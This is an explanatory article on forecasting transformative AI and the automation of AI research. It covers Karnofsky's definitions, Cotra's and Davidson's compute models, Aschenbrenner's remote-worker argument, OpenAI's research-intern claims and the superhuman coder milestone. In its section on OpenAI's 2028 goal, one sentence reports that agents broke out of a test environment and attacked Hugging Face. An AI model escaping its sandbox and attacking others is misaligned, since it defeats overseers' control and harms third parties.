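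The automation of research was one of three routes to transformative AI in 2016, and with PASTA it became the centre of the forecast. An AI that replaced most office workers but couldn't do science would meet the second condition of the 2016 definition without being PASTA. Karnofsky still considered all of science, from new manufacturing methods to biology, because he wanted to know when the whole world would change. His definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be or how much the AI may cost to run.

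### Transformative AI that nobody uses or notices

Suppose a company trains a model that could do most jobs, but keeps it on its own servers or isn't allowed to sell it. The model isn't transformative AI under Karnofsky's short definition, because no great change has happened, but it is under the second condition of his detailed definition, which depends only on what the AI is capable of. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other.

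Cotra's version also counts the unused model, because it depends on what would happen if people deployed the model widely. She forecasts when the training compute will become affordable, so she could be right even if regulation kept growth normal for another 20 years. As with Christiano's measure of takeoff, AI research could also speed up inside the company long before the effect was visible in the economy.

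An effect can also take a long time to become clear. Open Philanthropy suggested that by 1810 the industrial revolution may already have been bound to transform the world, although most of its impact came later. If AI scientists invented an energy source in 2030 that people credited with transforming the world by 2060, the AI would have met Karnofsky's first condition in 2030, but nobody could have known that for decades. Transformative AI is therefore a poor warning sign and works better as a description of what is at stake.

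### AI research as a special case

None of the three conditions in the 2016 definition clearly covers an AI that can do only AI research. The first is about AI that develops another technology, which Karnofsky distinguishes from technology based on AI itself. An AI that could do AI research but not chemistry or office work might therefore fail all three, even if it built a successor that met them within months.

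PASTA includes AI research, and Karnofsky noted that growth would be especially likely to explode if the systems were good at making better and cheaper versions of themselves. But he treated an intelligence explosion as possible rather than necessary, since systems as good as people at making more PASTA systems would be enough for explosive growth. The biological anchors forecast projected algorithmic progress as a trend that didn't depend on how good AI had become, so it left out AI's contribution to that progress.

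Cotra had pictured AI automating science in general, which would then accelerate all technology. In 2022 she changed her view and expected AI to automate AI research first, and the resulting acceleration to produce AI that could automate the rest of science. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI developers that made progress ten times as fast would need only one year. Cotra concluded that automating most machine learning research and engineering was enough to count as transformative, which is a lower bar than automating most remote work.

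Cotra also thought AI research might be easier to automate than other sciences. Developers can train models on huge amounts of code, and a program shows most of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it. Models might also learn the work from short tasks with quick feedback, which would avoid the most compute-intensive training in her original calculation. This lower bar was the most important of several reasons she raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She put the chance by 2050 at 60%.

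One reader objected that compute, not labour, limited AI research, since recent records on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge had come from fairly simple methods and a great deal of compute. This objection is a serious problem for the tenfold example. By Redwood Research's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in research speed with the same experiment compute would take about 66 times as much labour. Copies of an AI might supply that labour, but automating most tasks would not if people still had to do the rest at their old speed.

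Another reader accepted that AI could quickly test many small changes to existing methods, but doubted that this would lead to AI able to automate other sciences. Cotra's estimate therefore depended on how much of AI research was automated and how much that sped it up, but her 2022 revision did not model either. Davidson modeled both by extending the biological anchors.

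## Full automation in compute-centric takeoff models

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He kept the main assumption of the biological anchors forecast, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI capable of all these tasks using 2020 algorithms. He then modelled how AI that can do only part of the work helps to build AI that can do the rest.

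### From 20% to 100% of tasks

The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020. If people earned $50 trillion that year, including $1 trillion for writing emails, then writing emails would count for 2% of all tasks. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does on site, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak is cognitive but turning the wrench isn't.

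An AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use the AI, and could do so within a year by making it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who does it. For example, an AI that writes perfect emails hasn't automated email if there is only enough compute to run one copy.

Davidson called the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. In 2023 he thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

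These thresholds depend on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A model that could replace most office workers counts towards the percentage even if its owner never sells it. Under Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI, by contrast, slow adoption can delay the milestone after AI has become capable enough.

### The effective-compute gap

Davidson measured the distance between the two thresholds by the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do every task than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible. In his central scenario, training AI that can do 20% of tasks would take 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training AI that can do all of them would take 10³⁶.

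The evidence for these numbers was weak. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap a factor of about 100,000. Data on people suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this, "heroically" in his words, to a brain ten times the size and got a gap of only about 100. The brain comparison probably understates the gap, because AI can be far better than people at some tasks while still useless at others.

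A wider gap makes takeoff slower. But if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap also brings full automation sooner, because AI that can do 20% of the work arrives earlier and has longer to help.

### The feedback loop

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, is available in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers can change the inputs. It repeats the following steps:

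1. The effective compute in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. The model makes AI R&D slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI might do 40% of R&D tasks by the time it can do 20% of all tasks.
2. AI takes over those R&D tasks and people move to the others. At 40% automation, the amount of research done each year is between 1.7 and 4.6 times what people would do alone, depending on how many copies of the AI are running.
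3. The extra research improves software and hardware. Each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, or about 5 doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys.
4. Automation also makes the economy grow faster, which gives developers more money for training.
5. Software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending multiply together to give the effective compute of the next training run. If the run is larger than the last, AI can do more tasks.

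The model also assumes that once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, companies and governments recognize its value and increase their investment faster.

With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap takes about 5 years, compared with about 12 if AI never helped with the work. He also ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing inputs at random from the ranges he considered plausible. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in the biological anchors forecast with the same assumptions about training compute.

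Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* concludes from these results that "slow takeoff" is a misleading name, since progress can be gradual and continuous and still be very fast. Davidson thought the model left out some real delays, such as the time needed to deploy AI and retrain workers. He expected takeoff to take about 30% longer than the simulations suggested, but also raised his estimate of the chance that it would take less than a year, because AI might improve in a sudden jump.

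### Why the last tasks matter so much

Step 2 assumes that people can move to the tasks AI can't do. How much this helps depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

Suppose a research project has ten equally important tasks, with ten people working on each. AI takes over nine of them and does 100 times as much work on each as the people did. Let *h* be the amount of human work on the tenth task compared with before, which is 10 if everyone moves to it and 1 if nobody does. Economists often combine tasks with this formula:

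Total research work = (0.9 × 100^ρ + 0.1 × *h*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one task substitutes for another. The more negative it is, the more the project depends on its scarcest kind of work.

| Substitution between tasks | Everyone moves to the last task | Nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.5, Davidson's best guess | 68× | 28× |
| ρ = −2, the AI Futures Model's value for coding | 30× | 3.2× |
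| None | 10× | 1× |

Suppose research consists of ten equal tasks and AI automates nine of them, or 90% of the work. If extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, and workers cannot move to the remaining task, there is no speed-up. This could happen if the nine automated tasks were kinds of programming and the tenth was choosing experiments, which the programmers had never learned to do. If everyone can move to the tenth task, the gain is at most tenfold, however many copies of the AI there are. If AI then took over the tenth task, research work would rise from 10 times its original level to 100 times.

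*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes cheaper AI from more capable AI. This matters in the bottom row of the table, where making the nine automated tasks cheaper adds nothing, but halving the human-only share from 10% to 5% doubles the research if everyone can move to the remaining human-only tasks.

These figures are for research labour, but experiments also need compute. Redwood Research's rule of thumb is that ten times the labour with the same experiment compute makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast.

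Davidson's model allows for much larger gains. For 90% automation, his formulas give a range from 10 times as much research work, if AI only matches the people it replaces, to 1,000 times as much, if AI labour is unlimited. Much of this range comes from the choice of ρ, for which he had only loosely relevant evidence. The model does include a limit from experiment compute, which has the same role in software research as machines and equipment have in the rest of the economy.

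### Full automation of AI research

Cotra already expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of science, and Davidson's 2023 simulations tracked AI R&D tasks separately. AI took a median of 4.3 years to go from 20% to 100% of those tasks. This was longer than for the whole economy, because in many runs AI had automated much of AI R&D before it could do 20% of all work.

He also thought it more likely than not that software progress would then keep accelerating by itself. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden at the research organisation Forethought, models this later stage. Its results depend on four quantities: how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

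The second of these is *r*, the returns to research effort, which determines whether progress speeds up or fades once AI does all the research. More exactly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The table shows why the dividing line is 1:

| *r* | Work for each doubling of software, compared with the one before | Size of AI workforce, compared with the one before | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
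|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 2× | 2× |
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 1× |
| 2 | 1.4× | 2× | 0.7× |

This table assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Chan and colleagues allow for other possibilities with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. When AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1.

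Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 1, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last, and nine would take almost nine years.

The data can't rule out either case. The 90% ranges for *r* in the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1. A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but progress should less than double because researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

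A likely reason is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make *r* too high for a period when the supply of chips is fixed. Other errors make *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting researchers doesn't capture the value of AI that has better ideas than any of them.

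### Whether chips would hold research back

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily AI developers can replace research compute with labour. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so more AI labour could keep progress accelerating. In another model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found almost no substitution, so ten times as many researchers would achieve hardly anything extra without more chips.

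More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this. Suppose a laboratory has enough hardware for 100 experiments a year, each of which must be 1% of the size of its largest training run. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, each experiment achieves twice as much, but so does the largest training run. To stay at 1% of that run, each experiment must use as much hardware as before, so the laboratory can still run only 100 a year.

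The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments have to get larger as frontier models do. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and better methods might make this possible more often. But some improvements show their value only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research compute and wages, and their two models led to opposite conclusions, so their work helps identify what to measure more than it settles the question.

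Tasks that AI can't do are a separate obstacle. In research that Chan and colleagues cite, Davidson and three economists found that explosive growth is still possible in principle if AI automates both software and hardware research quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will remain or how much they will slow everything else.

### GATE and the earlier dates

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, uses Davidson's gap to convert effective compute into a share of automated tasks. Its inputs are the share that AI has already automated, the effective compute at which AI can do every task, and the gap. Suppose the starting share is 10%, full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is 10,000. Automation stays at 10% until training runs reach 10³² FLOP, then rises by 22.5 percentage points with every tenfold increase.

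In this model, automation raises economic output, and the economy reinvests some of it in chips and AI research. Epoch AI left out AI's effect on other technology, partly because including it can produce unlimited growth, which the model's method can't handle. Users can also make investors uncertain whether AI will ever automate all tasks. In that version, investors can't tell whether automation will stop at 80% until it gets there, so fast progress on the early tasks is weak evidence about whether the last ones will be automated.

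According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose in 2023. With later data on compute and algorithms, it gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* gives 2034 with its median settings.

Software accounts for much of the difference. Davidson kept Cotra's assumption that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years before AI begins to help, and called it conservative. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time at four and a half months. Davidson also tested a much lower compute requirement for AGI, with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This brought the median date forward from 2043 to 2034 and shortened takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

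### A model with eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes a model that Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours in early 2026. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, which it simplifies. Its main equation is

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the labour on each rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Tasks cannot substitute for one another, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

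Kwa's assumptions put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so extra labour speeds up research much less than in Redwood Research's rule of thumb. At 90% automation, the remaining tasks get ten times as much labour, but with the same compute and software, research is only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast as with no automation. At 99%, it is 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

The share of automated tasks follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching but never reaching 100%. Kwa assumed that the share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Going from 20% to 99% takes about 8,000 to 80 billion times as much effective compute, depending on how steep the curve is. Davidson's best guess for going from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks is near the bottom of that range.

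The median simulation still reaches 99% in 2032, because effective compute grows quickly. At the start of the model, software efficiency rises fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute rises 13-fold. By 2035 research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times what it was, with growth in compute contributing more than growth in labour.

Without that growth in compute and human labour, progress in the model would eventually slow. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, doubling software efficiency increases the pace of research by at most 18%, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas reduces it by at least 19%. Kwa's date is therefore a forecast of automation without a software intelligence explosion. The model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Kwa regards the model as a guide to when automation arrives, but not to what follows.

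Kwa also left out time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long those tasks take a person. The AI Futures Model extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizons. Kwa found that changing one of the model's parameters, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move its date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine this parameter, and that more direct measures, such as labour uplift, would give narrower ranges.

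In Kwa's model, an uplift of 2 corresponds to 50% automation, so studies of uplift could supply the starting point. But he took his starting range partly from asking around. Most of the uncertainty about the date comes from how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute each further step of automation takes. Kwa would have liked to test the model against past data, but AI did too little of the research before 2025 for that to be useful.

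### Work that creates new tasks

These models assume that the set of tasks stays fixed as AI automates them. Davidson acknowledged in a note that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones. *GATE* also leaves new tasks out.

Suppose coding made up 60% of a laboratory's paid work in 2020, and choosing and interpreting experiments made up the other 40%. AI then takes over all the coding. If all the staff moved to experiments, human work on experiments would rise 2.5-fold. But if they had to spend half their time checking the AI's code, it would rise only 1.25-fold, even though AI has automated 60% of the 2020 work in both cases.

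If AI then learns to choose and interpret experiments, it will have automated 100% of the tasks on the 2020 list. But the staff will still be working full time, and research will still have to wait for them to check the code.

Weighting tasks by what people currently earn from them would include the checking, but it creates a different problem. Once AI does a task, people stop earning money from it, so the task no longer counts. The measure then covers only work that AI hasn't taken over, and the percentage automated stays near zero however much AI can do.

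Company figures also have to use some list of tasks. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its R&D work that AI did by itself, with people supervising only at a high level. That share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. If staff keep finding new work, it could level off while AI continues to take over old tasks.

New tasks are less of a problem for full automation than for a threshold such as 20% or 90%, if full automation includes tasks nobody does yet. If AI could do anything that researchers might turn to next, the weights given to tasks would no longer matter. A company could test this by giving an AI a researcher's job and seeing whether it could keep doing the job as the work changed.

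## The drop-in remote worker and the automated AI researcher

A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that a company can employ much as it would a person who works from home. An automated AI researcher is an AI that does the whole job of a researcher at an AI laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner used both ideas in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He asked when AI could hold a job, whereas Davidson had asked what share of tasks it could do.

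OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he had a financial interest in the subject of his forecast.

### From remote worker to researcher

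The first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, describes an agent that "joins your company, is onboarded like a new human hire", exchanges messages with colleagues and uses the company's software. It can complete a big project by working alone for the equivalent of weeks. The employer doesn't have to reorganise anything to use it, as it would for weaker models. Aschenbrenner thought the drop-in worker might arrive before companies had finished adapting to those weaker models. The economic value of AI would then jump, an effect he compared to a sonic boom.

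The automated AI researcher is a drop-in remote worker whose job is AI research. The second essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, breaks that job into reading the literature, coming up with questions or ideas, writing experiments to test them, interpreting the results, and starting again. People do all of this on computers, so an AI could do it without robots or a biology laboratory. Aschenbrenner set the same standard for AGI, a system that "could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". He needed AI to automate only this one profession, rather than all of science as Karnofsky's PASTA had to, because he expected the automated researchers to solve the remaining problems.

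### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner based his dates on effective compute, which he counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. Effective compute had risen by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He wrote that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in that time.

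He expected effective compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of 5, or 100,000-fold. If a similar increase in effective compute brought a similar increase in ability, AI would match experts by the end of 2027. He acknowledged that progress might stall, for example if developers ran out of training data.

He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, early language models had to answer mathematics problems immediately. He estimated that letting them work in steps helped as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. GPT-4's success rate on METR's tests of AI agents rose from 5% for the basic version to nearly 40% with further training and better tools.

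A chatbot would need three more abilities to become a drop-in worker: learning about its employer from documents and old messages, using a computer as people do, and thinking for much longer. Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. At that rate, a 40-hour week of thinking takes 240,000 tokens, and a project lasting months takes millions. GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to several minutes of human thinking.

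The forecast of unhobbling has held up well, since agents now use computers and complete research tasks that would take a person a day. The comparison with schoolchildren is less convincing. GPT-4 matched a good student on exams but couldn't keep working on a project for an afternoon, so no single age described it. The comparison also gives no way to work out how many orders of magnitude separate a student from a researcher.

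### A hundred million researchers

Once AI could do the job, a company could run many copies. Aschenbrenner estimated the number as follows:

1. A leading developer would have tens of millions of chips by 2027, each worth about $1 an hour. Suppose it has 30 million.
2. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from a version of GPT-4. The chips could therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
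3. A person thinks about 6,000 tokens an hour, so this is the thinking of roughly 170 million people. Aschenbrenner rounded it to 200 million.
4. Keeping half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of 100 million researchers, working day and night.

The estimate assumes that better models will cost no more per token, and that a token of AI thought accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. If an AI needed 100 times as many tokens as a person to do the same research, the company would still have the equivalent of a million researchers, compared with the few hundred that leading laboratories had at the time.

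Aschenbrenner added that a company could run fewer copies at a higher speed. By a rule he cites, it can replace *k*³ copies with one that runs *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 5, he calculated that 100 million researchers at five times human speed would become about a million at 100 times human speed. This appears to count the initial speed twice. At five times human speed, 20 million copies could do the thinking of 100 million people, and the rule would turn them into 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed. He said the exact numbers didn't matter much, and the argument needs only a very large increase in labour.

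His main conclusion was that these researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms would improve by 5 orders of magnitude in a decade, so doing this in one year would require research to go ten times as fast. He considered a tenfold speedup a conservative estimate for a millionfold increase in research effort.

It probably is, by the rules of thumb used earlier. If research speed is proportional to labour raised to some power, a tenfold gain from a millionfold increase in labour requires a power of only 0.17. Redwood Research's 0.55 would give a gain of about 2,000-fold, and Kwa's range of 0.1 to 0.35 would give between 4-fold and 126-fold. But nobody has measured this power over anything close to a millionfold increase.

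### His replies to the bottlenecks

Aschenbrenner considered a shortage of compute for experiments the most important bottleneck. But he argued that automated researchers could test more ideas at small scale, write code with fewer bugs and choose their experiments better. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that this could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. An intern at one laboratory told him that a senior researcher could already predict the results of many experiments the intern suggested. An AI that had learned from millions of experiments might have even better judgement than the senior researcher.

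He credited the most compelling counterargument to his friend James Bradbury. Academic machine learning has tens of thousands of researchers, yet most progress on leading models comes from perhaps a thousand people at companies. If extra labour speeds up research so much, the academics should contribute more. Bradbury's explanation was that they don't have enough compute.

Aschenbrenner answered that few strong academics worked on language models and that those who did lacked the laboratories' unpublished knowledge. He also mentioned a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but wasn't progressing much faster. These are good reasons not to equate academics with a laboratory's own staff, but they don't show that a laboratory with a million times the staff and the same chips would go ten times as fast. The later estimates by Whitfill and Wu are mixed on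 this question.

Another problem was that the last part of the job might be hard to automate. Aschenbrenner accepted that people would then limit the whole process, and offered a slower schedule:

| Period | What AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Most of an engineer's work, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027–28 | More than 90% of research | 3 times or more |
| 2028–29 | All of it | 10 times or more |

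He also considered whether new ideas would become too hard to find. Algorithms had become about 100 times as efficient in four years, while he thought the research effort at a leading laboratory had grown tenfold at most. That suggested automated researchers could keep progress accelerating. But as with the later estimates of *r*, growth in computing power may explain part of the gain.

His other reply, which doesn't depend on this calculation, was that even if the acceleration faded, a millionfold increase in labour could first bring a very large gain. He agreed that algorithms have physical limits, since another 25 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations, but he thought 5 more were achievable.

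### What the comparison with a worker leaves out

A drop-in worker is easy to imagine because employers already know how to recruit people, give them projects and judge their work. Anthropic has used a similar comparison in a safety threshold, to an entry-level remote researcher. But an AI's skills are much less even than an employee's. Aschenbrenner expected that by the time AI matched people at the part of the job it did worst, it would already be far better than them at coding, so a drop-in worker would never have the same mix of abilities as an ordinary colleague.

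AI can also help a great deal before it replaces anyone. A laboratory that measured progress only by counting AI employees would record none, even if coding tools had nearly doubled its researchers' productivity. Aschenbrenner's slower schedule allows for such gains, but the term "drop-in remote worker" doesn't describe them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave an example of AI's uneven ability in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that he had written all his code by hand, without even autocomplete, until about a year earlier. AI could now complete in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but he still wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

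An agent that could do that week of coding without help but couldn't choose a project would come close to being a drop-in remote worker. Aschenbrenner's worker gets its projects from an employer, as many junior employees do, though he wanted it to manage weeks of work. But the agent wouldn't be an automated AI researcher, because that job includes coming up with questions, and the agent might still leave the most important research decisions to people.

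Seniority matters more when chips are scarce. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 20 experiments a month, and one in 20 of a junior researcher's ideas works, compared with one in five of a senior researcher's. Testing the junior researcher's ideas would produce one success a month, and testing the senior researcher's would produce four. Hiring a thousand more juniors wouldn't help, because the laboratory could still run only 20 experiments. Aschenbrenner had this difference in mind when he asked readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford rather than 100 million interns, though he expected the interns to come first.

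### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI (2025) used the comparison with employees to set two dated goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Pachocki said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" using significant compute. It aimed for a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company might be totally wrong and had badly missed goals before. Asked when AGI would arrive, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and offered the 2028 goal instead, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports.

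On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. By then the company defined the intern by the tasks it could do under human direction, whereas Pachocki had earlier defined it by how much it helped the staff. That help is harder to establish, and OpenAI's evidence for it was less direct. Its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more compute. OpenAI said many of its staff had the impression that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the figures it reported.

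The most widely quoted figure was 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly notes that the figure shows how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

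Other results came closer to testing the intern's ability. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan said at a company event on 29 September that the company's models now completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help (Constantin, 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*).

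If both figures described the same tasks, the agents would have to succeed at more than two thirds of them, because fewer than half of the successes came without help. But the second figure is more recent, and the models may have improved in between. Both figures cover tasks of about a day or less, while OpenAI's definition includes tasks that take a few days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. But OpenAI also published results that made the intern look less independent, which makes its account more believable. The definition allows for human direction, so the company may have met its goal despite frequent intervention. Needing that much intervention still puts the intern well short of Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, which could finish a project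 lasting weeks on its own.

The intern also took some effort to use well. OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of AI computing a day in mid-August, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Part of this gap may come from differences in the researchers' work, but it fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that people would take time to adapt to AI that wasn't yet a drop-in worker. The intern had taken over some work without replacing anyone's whole job. Researchers asked other teams for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

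### The goal for 2028

OpenAI's automated researcher would be more like an organisation than an employee. In an MIT Technology Review interview summarised by The Decoder, Pachocki said he expected "a whole research lab in a data center", made up of many agents, with people still in charge and setting the goals. OpenAI's September post likewise describes a researcher working under human supervision. According to Kahn, however, the system could set its own research questions. It would have to do so to meet Aschenbrenner's definition.

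OpenAI could also miss the date because it chooses to slow down. On the day it announced the intern, Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

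## The superhuman coder and the automated coder

The superhuman coder (SC) is an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, while running much faster and in many copies. The automated coder (AC) only has to replace a developer's existing coding staff. Both require less capability than the automated researcher that Aschenbrenner and OpenAI described, because people could still choose the experiments and judge the results.

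The superhuman coder milestone comes from the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

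### The definition at a company of 1,000 researchers

Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's full definition, a company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's top coder. The agents must also have enough varied expertise to be 30 times faster than other top coders with different skills. Speed is measured by time per task, so an agent that worked at ten times human speed would meet the speed requirement if it needed a third as many steps.

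A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore need to be able to run 30,000 agents. A task that takes its top coder 30 days would take an agent one day. Together the agents could do the work of 900,000 top coders, if the company had that much useful coding to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected OpenBrain to have the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in 2027. Five percent of that compute is equivalent to 500,000 H100s, or about 17 for each agent.

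*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) counts research engineers instead of all researchers. If 400 of the 1,000 researchers were engineers, the company would need only 12,000 agents. An AI as skilled as the top coder would not qualify under either version if it worked at human speed or needed half the company's compute.

The definition covers implementing experiments, including running and monitoring them, but not choosing or interpreting them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master implementation first because developers have a lot of code to train on and can easily check whether a program works. These checks also make it easier to generate more training data. Checking whether a research direction was a good choice is much harder.

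### The fivefold estimate

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times as fast. They supposed that coding itself would go about 100 times faster, given the agents' speed, number and skill. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. The estimate multiplies five guesses about how a laboratory could take advantage of so much cheap coding:

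| Effect | Speed-up | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |

The midpoints here are geometric means, and before rounding they multiply to about 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own calculation gave the same figure, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. They settled on 5 and called it a guess. The estimate could be too low because it ignores any help the AI gives with selecting experiments, or too high because extending the method to the next milestone gave an implausibly large number.

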